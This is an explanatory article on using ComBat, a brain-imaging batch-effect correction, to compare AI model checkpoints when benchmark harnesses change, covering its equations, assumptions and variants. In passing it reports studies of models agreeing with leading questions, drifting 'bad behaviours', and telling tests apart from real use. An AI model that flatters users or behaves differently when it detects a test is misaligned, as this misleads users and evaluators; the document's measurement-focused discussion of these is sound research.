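# Comparing AI model checkpoints when the evaluation harness changes: what ComBat, the brain-imaging correction for scanner differences, can and cannot do

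## Why a harness upgrade resembles a scanner upgrade

ComBat is a statistical method for removing from a dataset the differences caused by measuring equipment. It began in genomics, and brain-imaging researchers now use it widely in studies that pool scans from several scanners or change scanners partway through. People who test AI models have a similar problem. They score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers), and both the models and the software that runs the benchmarks change over time. A higher score can then come from a better model, different software, or both.

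On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a major upgrade to its harness for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of something that needs fixing, then edits the code, and automated tests check whether the fix works. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the upgrade changed the scaffolding (the program that lets the model take actions and see their results), the environments in which the code runs, and the limits on how many tokens, or word-pieces, a model may use. Epoch AI re-ran key models on the new version, 2.0.0, and performance improved significantly. The changelog doesn't include the size of the improvement or how much each change contributed. The default chart now shows only results from version 2.0.0 on.

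Cutting the chart there is the safe choice, but it removes any older model that Epoch AI did not re-run from the default view. By 6 March, three smaller releases had followed. These did not call for a cut, because Epoch AI expected none of them to change existing scores.

(The benchmark itself has since worn out. Eleven days after the upgrade, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had met its problems in training, and by September the top score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* stood at 97%. The measuring problem is the same on any benchmark that outlives its software.)

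Multiple sclerosis gradually reduces brain volume. University Hospital Basel had been scanning a group of patients with the disease for about a decade when it replaced its 1.5-tesla MRI scanner with a 3-tesla one in 2016. *Brain atrophy measurement over a MRI scanner change in multiple sclerosis* (Sinnecker, Schädelin and colleagues, 2022) compared the last scan on the old machine with the first on the new one, typically taken three and a half months later. Brain volume appeared to fall by an average of 4.1% in 20 patients. It also appeared to fall by an average of 3.4% in 26 healthy people scanned before and after the same change, but healthy brains do not shrink that much in a few months. The researchers attributed the 3.4% to the scanner and added it back, which left the patients with a loss of 0.7%.

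A scanner change can even make a shrinking brain structure appear to grow. In *Brain MRI detects early-stage alterations and disease progression in Friedreich ataxia*, the measured volume of the cerebellum fell by 0.7% a year when both scans came from the same scanner, and rose by 1.3% a year when the scanner was upgraded between them.

### The terms, and how they match up

An evaluation harness is the software and settings that present tasks to a model, run it and score its answers, including the prompts, tools, time and memory limits, and scoring code. More than two dozen harnesses exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. The scaffold is the part of a harness that lets a model act over many steps. On tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, switching only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according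 to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Other changes have little effect. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024), one small model scored 46.59% on one release of a popular open-source harness and 46.41% on a later release, and a patch to the later release eliminated the difference.

A checkpoint is one fixed version of a model, such as a saved training state or a dated release. A model line is a series of checkpoints that share a name or an origin.

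In statistics, a batch is a group of measurements made under the same technical conditions. A batch effect is a systematic difference between batches caused by the measurement process rather than by what is being measured. *Image harmonization* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a review of correction methods for brain scans, lists software and hardware upgrades in long-running studies among the causes of batch effects.

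A feature is one of the many quantities measured on each subject. Each feature needs its own correction because one upgrade can affect features very differently. *Measurement Variability Following MRI System Upgrade* followed healthy volunteers across an upgrade and found apparent increases of up to 6.4% in the volume of regions of the outer brain and up to 8.5% in deeper ones, while the measured volume of white-matter lesions fell by 68%. A harness upgrade will probably affect benchmarks unevenly too. For example, a longer time limit may raise scores on coding tasks but have no effect on a multiple-choice quiz.

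A covariate is a known property, such as a person's age or a model's release date, whose influence the correction should preserve. If one hospital's patients are older, a correction without covariates could remove differences caused by age as if the scanner had caused them.

| Role | Brain-imaging study | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Scans from one scanner | Scores from one harness version |
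| Feature | Thickness or volume of one brain region | Score on one benchmark or task category |
| Subject | Participant | Model line |
| Occasion | Visit | Checkpoint |
| Covariate | Age at the scan | Release date |
| Link between batches | A person who goes through both scanners within a short time | An unchanged checkpoint that the evaluator runs on both versions |

The analogy is weakest in the "subject" row. A participant has the same brain at every visit, only a few months or years older, but the next checkpoint in a model line may be a newly trained network that shares little with its predecessor. We therefore have less reason to expect its score to resemble the previous one. Longitudinal ComBat, the variant for repeated visits, relies on that resemblance.

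### The basic equation

In its simplest form, a benchmark score has three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{model's contribution} + \text{harness's contribution} + \text{noise}$$

Write $m$ for the model's contribution and $b$ for the harness's (the batch effect). If an evaluator ran checkpoint 1 on harness A and checkpoint 2 on harness B, the difference between the two scores is

$$y_{2,B} - y_{1,A} = (m_2 - m_1) + (b_B - b_A) + \text{noise}.$$

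Suppose the score rose from 60 to 72. The new checkpoint might be 12 points better, or 4 points better with the new harness adding the other 8, or even 3 points worse with the harness adding 15. Running more tasks would reduce the noise but wouldn't resolve this ambiguity. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two possible causes changed together, so we can't tell from the data which one produced the result.

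Public leaderboards often make it hard to separate a model's effect on the score from its scaffold's. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) examined 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified covering 111 models, and found that 93 of the models appeared in only one scaffold. A statistical analysis will still divide the credit between model and scaffold for such runs, but the division depends mostly on the analysis's built-in assumptions and very little on the data.

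The noise term isn't small either. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 15 simulated customer-service tasks with an identical configuration. The score rose from 0.733 on the first run to 0.867 on the second. That is a difference of only two tasks, but on a chart it would look like a meaningful model upgrade.

The three-part equation also omits the interaction between model and harness, which arises when a harness suits some models better than others. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) includes this interaction as a fourth part. The paper tested five models under five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks, and the harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The three-part equation therefore holds only when an upgrade raises every model's score by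 roughly the same amount, which an evaluator has to check case by case.

### A stored checkpoint does not age

The largest difference between the two fields favours the AI evaluator, because a saved checkpoint stays the same while a brain changes between scans. In Basel, the old scanner was gone, so Sinnecker and colleagues could not scan anyone on both machines at around the same time. They had to assume that the healthy volunteers' brains had stayed the same over the interval, which they call a biological simplification. Better-equipped studies scan "traveling subjects" on several machines within a short time, though even these people age slightly between scans.

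An evaluator who has kept a checkpoint and the old harness code can run that checkpoint on both versions of the harness. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the model's contribution and leaves the harness difference plus noise. A checkpoint used this way is an anchor checkpoint.

Even with anchors, ComBat is useful, mainly because re-running every model is expensive and some old models are unavailable. Companies retire the models they serve. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models between July and October 2026, but three were retired before the last set of questions. Other models never became available to outsiders. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developers of the first Llama model had to copy scores for Google's PaLM from a technical report because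 they could not run it. Evaluators cannot produce new scores for models like these, so they must either correct the old scores or drop them.

A model's name in a company's interface does not always refer to the same checkpoint, because providers update models without changing their names (Kaplan, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026). In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same interface, two months apart. In August, bad behaviours outnumbered good ones about tenfold, and in October good behaviours outnumbered bad ones by about as much. An evaluator who had used that name as an anchor across a harness upgrade would have attributed the whole reversal to the harness. Epoch AI found that even open models, whose weights anyone can download, score differently depending on which company serves them. The safest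 anchors are models that the evaluator stores and runs locally.

### Capability drift and behaviour drift

One way the model's contribution can change is capability drift, a change in what successive checkpoints can do. *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks in biology, gives an example with the harness held fixed. In the Claude Code harness, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3 of 21 tasks at least once in three tries, and Opus 4.8 solved 8. GPT-5.4 showed an equally large difference between harnesses, solving 1 task in Codex and 6 in another called PI. The Opus gain is better supported. If a task counts only when the model solves it in at least two of the three tries, Opus still improves, from 2 tasks to 6, but GPT-5.4 goes from 1 to 0, so much of GPT-5.4's gain may be luck.

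Behaviour drift is a change in what checkpoints tend to do, such as how often they refuse requests, how honest they are, or how toxic their language is. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the newer GPT and Claude models it tested refused much less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more often.

The difference between capability and refusal rates matters for a correction that is supposed to preserve real change. Capability mostly rises with release date, somewhat as brain volume falls with age, so release date is a natural covariate. Refusal rates depend on what each developer decided to train for. If they fall in one developer's models and rise in another's, a single trend fitted across developers could show no change.

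Behaviour scores also depend on harness settings that look harmless. Parikh measured how much more often models agree with a leading question ("Luna is the better choice, right?") than with a neutral one. In the GPT line, the effect went from +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for a recent release. But during the study, Parikh also raised the reply limit from 512 tokens to 8,192 for later models and for those that reason before answering, and lists this change as a possible confound. It probably doesn't explain the whole trend, since GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, was already at −16, but how much it does explain is unknown.

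### Can the correction carry over?

Brain researchers already use ComBat to draw one trend through measurements from different equipment, which is the task evaluators face. *Acceleration of Brain Atrophy and Progression From Normal Cognition* used scans from a 1.5-tesla scanner for 1995 to 2005 and from a 3-tesla scanner at another institution for 2015 to 2023. It applied longitudinal ComBat and then calculated each participant's yearly rate of brain shrinkage across the whole period. Evaluators who want to do the same for model lines need to know whether ComBat can remove a harness's contribution from benchmark scores without removing real differences between checkpoints, and when to believe the result.

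Searches of the web and of preprints in December 2026 found no use of ComBat on benchmark scores. The closest method was a correction that Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, describe as analogous to ComBat. They measured how well models can tell a test from real use by showing them transcripts of conversations, and found that the scores depended partly on which model had written the transcript. To reduce this effect, they grouped the real-use transcripts by the writing model's family and the type of conversation, and rescaled the scores in each group to a common average and spread. They gave the rescaled value a weight of 10% because some groups were small. The corrected results were closer to an unconfounded reference for the six models they checked. However, their batches are sources of transcripts rather than harness versions, and unlike ComBat, their procedure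 uses no covariates and does not pool information across features. The case for using ComBat on harness versions therefore has to rest on ComBat's assumptions and on evaluations in which someone ran the same models on two harnesses.

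## How ComBat estimates and removes a scanner effect

Johnson, Li and Rabinovic developed ComBat in 2007 for gene-expression microarrays, chips that measure the activity of many genes at once. Laboratories process these chips in batches, and statisticians already had methods for correcting the resulting batch effects. But according to the abstract in Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, those methods were often complicated and needed batches of more than 25 samples, while most microarray studies were much smaller. ComBat was meant to work with small batches. *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (Chen, Grennan and colleagues, 2011) compared six correction programs and found that ComBat beat the other five by most metrics.

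Brain-imaging data have a similar shape, with many features and often few subjects per batch. *Harmonization of multi-site diffusion tensor imaging data* (Fortin, Parker and colleagues, 2017) adapted ComBat to diffusion imaging, a form of MRI that measures how water moves through brain tissue. *Harmonization of cortical thickness measurements across scanners and sites* (Fortin, Cullen and colleagues, 2018) then applied it to the thickness of 98 regions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in scans from 11 scanners. One of those scanners contributed only 16 participants. An evaluator's table of scores may be even smaller, because each harness version may score only a few checkpoints before the next upgrade.

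### The model

The crudest correction is to subtract each scanner's average reading, but this ignores the covariates. A regression is better because it estimates the effects of the covariates and the scanner together, so the researcher can subtract only the scanner's effect. As Fortin and colleagues explain in the cortical-thickness study, ComBat extends this regression. It also accounts for differences in how much scanners' readings vary, and it makes the estimates more stable for scanners with few participants.

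For scanner $i$, participant $j$ and feature $v$ (here a brain region), the model is

$$y_{ijv} = \alpha_v + X_{ij}\beta_v + \gamma_{iv} + \delta_{iv}\,\varepsilon_{ijv}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ijv} \sim N(0, \sigma_v^2).$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is the overall mean of the feature, $X_{ij}$ holds the participant's covariates, such as age and sex, and $\beta_v$ is each covariate's effect on the feature. The scanner's additive term $\gamma_{iv}$ shifts every reading up or down, and its multiplicative term $\delta_{iv}$ stretches or shrinks the error $\varepsilon_{ijv}$, which is whatever remains after the mean, the covariates and the shift. In one of the two datasets in the cortical-thickness study, readings from Massachusetts General Hospital were lower overall, a difference in $\gamma$, while readings from the Texas and Michigan sites varied more, a difference in $\delta$.

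ComBat estimates a separate $\gamma$ and $\delta$ for each feature on each scanner. In the diffusion study, Fortin and colleagues also tried a simpler method that gave each scanner one shift and one scaling factor for the whole brain. It brought the scanners' overall averages together but left large differences in particular regions. Adding the same harness correction to every benchmark score would probably fail in the same way.

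### Standardising the features

ComBat first fits the regression separately for each feature. The fit needs one extra rule, because adding 5 to the overall mean and subtracting 5 from every scanner's shift would leave the predictions unchanged. As Kim, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging*, explain, the model would have infinitely many solutions without such a rule. ComBat therefore requires that the shifts, weighted by the number of scans $n_i$ from each scanner, sum to zero:

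$$\sum_i n_i \hat\gamma_{iv} = 0.$$

ComBat can't determine which scanner is right, so it adjusts the values from all of them towards a weighted average. If 90% of the scans came from the old scanner, the corrected values will be close to that scanner's scale. An evaluator would usually prefer scores on the current harness's scale, and Hu and colleagues list a variant, BM-ComBat, that adjusts everything to a chosen reference batch.

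Next, ComBat subtracts the mean and the covariate effects from each reading and divides by the feature's estimated standard deviation:

$$z_{ijv} = \frac{y_{ijv} - \hat\alpha_v - X_{ij}\hat\beta_v}{\hat\sigma_v}.$$

ComBat leaves the scanner's shift in $z$ because the next steps estimate it more carefully. From here on, $\gamma$ is in standard deviations rather than millimetres. This puts thick and thin regions on a common scale, so that ComBat can pool information across them.

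### Learning what is typical for a scanner

For each scanner and feature, the average of the $z$ values gives a raw estimate of the shift, $\hat\gamma_{iv}$, and their variance gives a raw estimate of the squared spread, $\hat\delta^2_{iv}$. With five participants, both are very noisy.

ComBat then looks at all the features from one scanner together. It assumes that their shifts come from a normal distribution and their squared spreads from an inverse gamma distribution, which allows only positive values and has a long upper tail:

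$$\gamma_{iv} \sim N(\bar\gamma_i, \tau_i^2), \qquad \delta^2_{iv} \sim \text{Inverse Gamma}(\lambda_i, \theta_i).$$

In Bayesian statistics, distributions like these are called priors, because they describe which values are plausible before anyone looks at the particular case. A prior normally comes from outside the data. ComBat calculates its priors from the data, which is why statisticians call the approach *empirical* Bayes. The centre $\bar\gamma_i$ is the average of the scanner's raw shifts across features, and $\tau_i^2$ is their variance. Likewise, if $D_i$ and $S_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the raw squared spreads, then

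$$\lambda_i = \frac{D_i^2 + 2S_i^2}{S_i^2}, \qquad \theta_i = \frac{D_i^3 + D_i S_i^2}{S_i^2}.$$

These formulas choose the inverse gamma distribution whose mean and variance match those in the data. In the diffusion study, which had two scanners and thousands of features, the priors fit the raw estimates well.

### The shrinkage step

ComBat now has two sources of information about a scanner's shift in one region: the readings for that region and the scanner's typical shift across all regions. The average of $n$ readings has a variance of $\delta^2/n$, and the prior has a variance of $\tau^2$. Bayes' theorem weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which gives

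$$\gamma^* = \frac{n\tau^2\,\hat\gamma + \delta^2\,\bar\gamma}{n\tau^2 + \delta^2}.$$

Suppose a scanner raises readings by 0.30 standard deviations on average ($\bar\gamma = 0.30$), but in one region the raw estimate is 0.90. Let $\tau^2 = 0.04$ and $\delta^2 = 1$. With five participants,

$$\gamma^* = \frac{5(0.04)(0.90) + 1(0.30)}{5(0.04) + 1} = \frac{0.48}{1.20} = 0.40,$$

and with 50 participants,

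$$\gamma^* = \frac{50(0.04)(0.90) + 1(0.30)}{50(0.04) + 1} = \frac{2.10}{3.00} = 0.70.$$

The raw estimate is the same in both cases, but it is more reliable with 50 participants than with five. With five, its standard error is about 0.45, so a gap of 0.60 from the scanner's average could easily be due to chance, and ComBat gives the region's own readings only a sixth of the weight. With 50, the standard error is 0.14, so the same gap is more than four standard errors wide, and the region's own readings get two-thirds of the weight. At 25 participants, the region's readings and the scanner's average would get equal weight.

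Statisticians call this borrowing strength. It helps small batches because the same scanner produced all the readings, so readings from other regions help estimate the scanner's effect on any one region. If a scanner has five participants and the study measures 62 regions, each region's raw shift is calculated from five readings, while the scanner's average shift is calculated from 310.

Those 310 numbers still come from only five people. If all five have an unusually thick cortex, the raw shifts will be too high in most regions, and so will the average that ComBat pulls them towards. Shrinkage reduces errors that differ from feature to feature but does little about errors that the features share. This could be a serious problem for benchmark scores, because a strong model usually does well on many benchmarks. If only three checkpoints ran on a new harness version and all were unusually strong,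 the harness could appear to raise scores on every benchmark, and pooling across benchmarks would not reveal the mistake.

Shrinkage also makes ComBat undercorrect a feature whose shift really is unusual. If the true shift in the example is 0.90, ComBat with five participants removes 0.40 and leaves 0.50 in the data. The same could happen to a coding benchmark that gains a lot from a longer time limit, if the evaluator corrects it together with a dozen quizzes that gain nothing.

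ComBat shrinks the spread in a similar way:

$$\delta^{2*} = \frac{\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (z_j - \gamma^*)^2}{n/2 + \lambda - 1}.$$

With a prior of $\lambda = 6$ and $\theta = 5$, the typical squared spread is 1. If a feature's squared deviations average 2, ComBat estimates its squared spread as 1.33 with five participants and 1.83 with 50. The formulas for the shift and the spread each use the other's result, so ComBat recalculates them in turn until both values settle, usually in fewer than 30 rounds.

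### Adjusting the data

Finally, ComBat removes the estimated shift, divides by the estimated spread, returns to the original units and adds back the mean and the covariate effects:

$$y^{\text{ComBat}}_{ijv} = \frac{\hat\sigma_v}{\delta^*_{iv}}\left(z_{ijv} - \gamma^*_{iv}\right) + \hat\alpha_v + X_{ij}\hat\beta_v.$$

Suppose the model predicts a thickness of 2.50 mm for a person of a certain age and sex, the standard deviation is 0.20 mm, and the scanner's reading is 2.80 mm. Then $z = 1.5$. If $\gamma^* = 0.40$ and $\delta^* = 1$, the corrected $z$ is 1.1, and the corrected thickness is $2.50 + 0.20 \times 1.1 = 2.72$ mm. With the same shift and $\delta^* = 1.1$, the corrected thickness would be 2.70 mm.

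The last two terms of the formula protect the effect of age. ComBat subtracts the fitted age effect before estimating the scanner's contribution and adds it back unchanged afterwards. It does this only for covariates the researcher lists. If one scanner's patients are sicker and illness isn't listed, ComBat will treat the average effect of illness as part of the scanner's shift and remove some or all of it.

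ComBat can work very well when the groups are comparable. The diffusion study used 105 healthy children and teenagers from each of two scanners, matched for age, gender, ethnicity and handedness. One of its measures was fractional anisotropy, which describes how strongly water moves in a single direction. Before correction, this measure differed significantly between the scanners in 69,475 of 69,693 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan). After ComBat, no voxels differed significantly. Because a method that erased all differences would achieve the same result, Fortin and colleagues also counted the voxels in which the measure was associated with age. They found 5,658 after ComBat, more than after any other method they tried. But the matching made the correction easy because it left age and scanner almost unrelated, which is rarely true of release date and harness version.

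### The assumptions

ComBat's correction depends on the following assumptions. Kim and colleagues state several of them explicitly, and the others follow from the equations.

1. The batch of every measurement is known, and everything inside a batch was measured in the same way.
2. A batch shifts a given feature by the same amount for every subject, and it stretches the errors by the same factor for every subject. A scanner that inflated readings only in older people would violate this.
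3. The covariates have straight-line effects that are the same in every batch, and the list of covariates includes every real difference between the batches.
4. The covariates are not strongly correlated with the batch. Otherwise the regression can't tell their effects apart.
5. The errors follow a normal distribution, with no floor, no ceiling and no long tail on one side.
6. Within a batch, the shifts of the different features come from one normal distribution, and their squared spreads from one inverse gamma distribution. The features therefore have to be comparable.
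7. Once the model has accounted for the covariates and the batch, the measurements are independent of each other.

Some of these are much easier to check than others. A histogram of the errors shows roughly whether they are normal, but errors can look normal even when the correction is unreliable. Kim and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller or less balanced samples from matched participants in two studies of older adults. As the samples shrank and the age gap between the studies widened, ComBat's estimates became unstable, but the errors remained about as normal as before.

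ComBat assumes that features are comparable, and whether they are is partly a matter of judgement. Standardising removes differences in units, but Beer, Tustison and colleagues report in *Longitudinal ComBat* (2020) that including features of very different sizes, such as the volume of a whole hemisphere alongside those of small regions, can still bias the results. They also advise correcting volumes and thicknesses separately. An evaluator might likewise correct accuracy scores separately from refusal rates.

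### Repeated measurements: longitudinal ComBat

Ordinary (cross-sectional) ComBat treats two scans of the same person as if they came from different people, so it does not use the similarity between the scans.

Longitudinal ComBat, which Beer and colleagues developed, adds one term for this:

$$y_{ijv}(t) = \alpha_v + X_j(t)\beta_v + \eta_{jv} + \gamma_{iv} + \delta_{iv}\,\varepsilon_{ijv}(t), \qquad \eta_{jv} \sim N(0, \rho_v^2).$$

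The new term $\eta_{jv}$ is a random intercept, which is how far a person's measurement for a region usually lies above or below what age, sex and the other covariates predict. It is called random because the model treats these personal offsets as draws from a normal distribution, so it also shrinks them when a person has few scans. ComBat subtracts the offset while standardising and adds it back at the end, and the steps in between stay the same.

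A new scanner might have scanned only five people, whose cortex is naturally 0.1 mm thicker than the covariates predict. Cross-sectional ComBat cannot distinguish this from a scanner effect, so it attributes part of the 0.1 mm to the scanner. Longitudinal ComBat can compare these scans with the same people's earlier scans from the old scanner, which show the same 0.1 mm difference.

Beer and colleagues tested the method on 663 participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. The participants were healthy, had mild cognitive impairment or had Alzheimer's disease, and had scans every 6 or 12 months for up to three years. The study had used 142 scanners at 58 sites, but 16 had produced only one scan each. The method needs at least two scans to estimate a scanner's effect, so the researchers dropped those 16, leaving 126. Before correction, all 62 brain regions showed both shifts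 and differences in spread between scanners. In every region, labelling the batches by scanner fitted the data better than labelling them by site, because many sites had used several machines or upgraded theirs.

The tests still found significant scanner effects of both kinds in all 62 regions after cross-sectional ComBat, but found none in any region after longitudinal ComBat. This contrast is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the tests used nearly the same regression as longitudinal ComBat, with the same random intercepts. It shows that the method did what it was designed to do, but not that it preserved the real changes in the brain.

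Correction only modestly changed the study's main result, which was how much faster the cortex thins in people with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers found significantly faster thinning in 30 regions with longitudinal ComBat, 27 with cross-sectional ComBat and 31 with uncorrected data. For the cross-sectional and uncorrected data, the final analysis included the scanner as a covariate. Nobody knows how many regions truly thin faster, so these counts don't show which method was most accurate.

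A simulation can test how often an analysis is right, because the researchers know which effects are real. Beer and colleagues randomly labelled some of the 197 healthy participants as patients. They added artificial disease effects of three strengths to six of the "patients'" brain regions and none to the other 56. They repeated this 1,000 times and measured how often the analysis detected the added effects (its power) and how often it reported an effect where there was none (its type I error, or false-positive rate). The conventional target for the false-positive rate is 5%.

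For a weak effect, longitudinal ComBat had a power of 80.1% and cross-sectional ComBat 55.0%. Uncorrected data had a power of 78.3%, nearly as high as longitudinal ComBat, so detecting more real effects isn't the main reason to prefer longitudinal ComBat over no correction. Its main advantage was fewer false alarms:

| Data | Scanner included in the final analysis? | Power for a weak effect | False-positive rate across the 56 unaffected regions |
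|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal ComBat | No | 80.1% | 1.8% to 8.6% |
| Longitudinal ComBat | Yes | 75.0% | 0.6% to 6.5% |
| Uncorrected | No | 78.3% | 4.3% to 14.5% |
| Uncorrected | Yes | 77.9% | 4.5% to 13.1% |

Even the corrected data produced too many false positives in most regions when the final analysis ignored the scanner. The false positive rate was below 5% in only 22 of the 56 regions. Including the scanner in the analysis raised that number to 49 but reduced power by about five percentage points. That seems like a good trade for an evaluator who is about to announce that a new checkpoint has improved.

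Longitudinal ComBat has two variants, which estimate a feature's error variance differently. The table's figures for it come from the variant that uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which accounts for the noise absorbed in fitting a model. The other variant averages the squared residuals, much as the original ComBat did, and so tends to underestimate the noise. It was the most powerful method for weak effects, but its false-positive rate ran from 6.0% to 15.1% when the final analysis left out the scanner, which is no better than with no correction. Anyone who cites longitudinal ComBat's good error control should therefore check which variant the software used.

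*Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods for magnetic resonance imaging*, a study of people scanned on several machines, recommends longitudinal ComBat for repeated diffusion scans because it has a lower false-positive rate. For structural scans made with uniform settings on machines from one manufacturer, it calls correction optional and sometimes best avoided. This makes sense because correction adds estimation error of its own, and removing a tiny batch effect brings little benefit. The same probably applies to harness patches that move scores by a fraction of a point.

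Longitudinal ComBat doesn't strictly require any participant to have used two scanners. Beer and colleagues restricted part of their data so that each participant appeared on only one scanner, and the corrected values differed significantly from those of the fuller dataset for only 4 of 92 scanners. They still recommend balancing participants across scanners as far as possible. When no one has used more than one scanner, telling a scanner that gives high readings from one whose participants have thick cortices depends more on the model's assumptions.

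The random intercept also lets each participant start from a different level but assumes that everyone with the same covariates changes at the same rate. That assumption may fit brains better than model lines. Beer and colleagues considered letting the rates differ from person to person, but left this out because it explained at most 0.7% more of the variation. Some AI developers' models improve much faster than others', so an evaluator should test that choice again rather than copy it.

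### Curved trends and lopsided distributions

Several extensions of ComBat relax its other assumptions. ComBat-GAM drops the requirement that covariates have straight-line effects (part of assumption 3). GAM stands for generalised additive model, a regression that fits a smooth curve whose shape comes from the data. *Harmonization of large MRI datasets for the analysis of brain imaging patterns* (2020) introduced the method for 10,477 scans from 18 studies, with participants aged 3 to 96. Over such a range, many brain measures follow curves. If one study scans children and another scans pensioners, a straight line will miss in different directions at different ages, and ordinary ComBat will attribute the misses to the studies. Capability scores often follow curves too, since progress on a benchmark slows as models approach the maximum. (A more recent method combines smooth curves with the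 random intercepts of longitudinal ComBat.)

ComBat-GAM still assumes normal errors, and for some measures that is badly wrong. Ho, Husein and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Cohort Harmonisation and Normative Modelling of Neuroimaging Data via Hierarchical GAMLSS*, pooled 88,126 observations of up to 237 brain features from six studies. One feature was the volume of white matter hypointensities, small patches that look dark on a scan. Most people have few and some have many, so the volumes cluster near zero with a long upper tail. Ordinary ComBat turned 16.2% of these volumes into negative numbers, and ComBat-GAM did the same to 13.4%. ComBat can likewise push benchmark scores below 0% or above 100%. If it estimates that a harness lowers scores by 5 points, a checkpoint that scored 97% will come out at 102%.

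Ho and colleagues propose an alternative that uses generalised additive models for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS). It can model a distribution's mean, spread, lopsidedness and heaviness of tails, and it allows each study to affect all four. It then corrects by rank instead of by subtraction. If a person's reading is at the 90th centile for their age and sex within their own study, the method replaces it with the 90th centile of the distribution with the study's effects set to zero. This is unlikely to produce impossible values as long as the fitted distribution has roughly the right shape. No feature lost more than 0.43% of its values.

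On other measures, GAMLSS was good but not clearly the best. GAMLSS and ComBat-GAM left almost no differences in average level between the studies, while ordinary ComBat left some. ComBat-GAM did slightly better than GAMLSS at making the full distributions match. To check that the correction had preserved real information, Ho and colleagues trained a program to predict people's ages from the corrected features. Its average error was 4.20 years with GAMLSS, 4.22 with ComBat-LS (a variant that preserves the effects of covariates on the spread as well as on the mean), and 4.48 with ordinary ComBat. The main reason to use GAMLSS is therefore how it handles features with awkward distributions.

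Like ComBat-GAM, GAMLSS allows curved trends, but it also allows errors that are not normally distributed. It still requires a record of which study each measurement came from, and the version that Ho and colleagues tested did not account for repeated scans of the same person when comparing studies. They had to run longitudinal ComBat within each study first, because a single model for everything was too demanding to compute.

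GAMLSS also lacks the pooling across features that made ComBat attractive for small batches. It handles each feature separately and shrinks a study's effect by comparing it with the other studies' effects on that feature. Ho and colleagues had six studies to compare and tens of thousands of participants. An evaluator with two harness versions would have only two effects from which to estimate how much harness effects usually vary, and would probably do better with a method that pools across benchmarks.

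## Preparing benchmark scores for correction

ComBat only estimates a harness's effect, so evaluators should first undo every change they can undo exactly from stored data. If only the scoring code changed, they can rescore the models' old answers with the new code. If some tasks changed, they can compare scores on the tasks that stayed the same. Changes that could make a model act differently, such as a new prompt, a new scaffold or a longer time limit, require new runs or a statistical model.

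Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, uses its version numbers to sort changes in a similar way. According to the announcement of version 4.0, a change in the first number means "rerun", because the tasks, prompts, tools or computing resources are different. A change in the second number means "regrade", because only the scoring is different, and a change in the third means that old scores still stand. Evaluators could label the versions of any harness this way, and only the "rerun" changes would then be candidates for ComBat.

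### New scoring or analysis code

HELM, a public benchmark suite that keeps adding models, includes a test of toxic language. The model continues a piece of text, and a commercial service called the Perspective API rates the continuation. The service's operators retrain it from time to time, often without telling users. In April 2023, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues sent the same stored continuations from 37 models through the service again, as reported in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The share rated toxic changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. The models that HELM had added most recently kept their old scores, which is consistent with the service having changed.

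Rescoring has to cover everything the old scorer scored. Researchers had also used the Perspective API to sort the opening texts into toxic and non-toxic. The version from 2020 or earlier labelled 21,744 openings as toxic, and the version from February 2023 labelled 11,676. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations but kept the old labels for the openings, the models looked less toxic than when they rescored both.

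Analysis code can also contain mistakes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports each model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It estimates this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures on about 230 tasks. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting code included a penalty that made these curves slightly too shallow, which tended to raise the time horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

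METR could fix this by refitting the curves to its existing results. ComBat would have been a poor substitute because the mistake pushed strong and weak models in opposite directions. The mistake had also made progress look faster than it was.

Saved text isn't always enough to regrade old runs. On Terminal-Bench, the scoring code inspects the computer after the model has finished, so the evaluator needs a copy of the files and programs the model left behind.

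### Repaired tasks

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that 28 needed repair, some for more than one reason. In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the tests did not match. In 43%, there were problems because something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the benchmark's release. In 29%, there were problems with the computing environment, such as too little memory. The repaired benchmark is Terminal-Bench 2.1.

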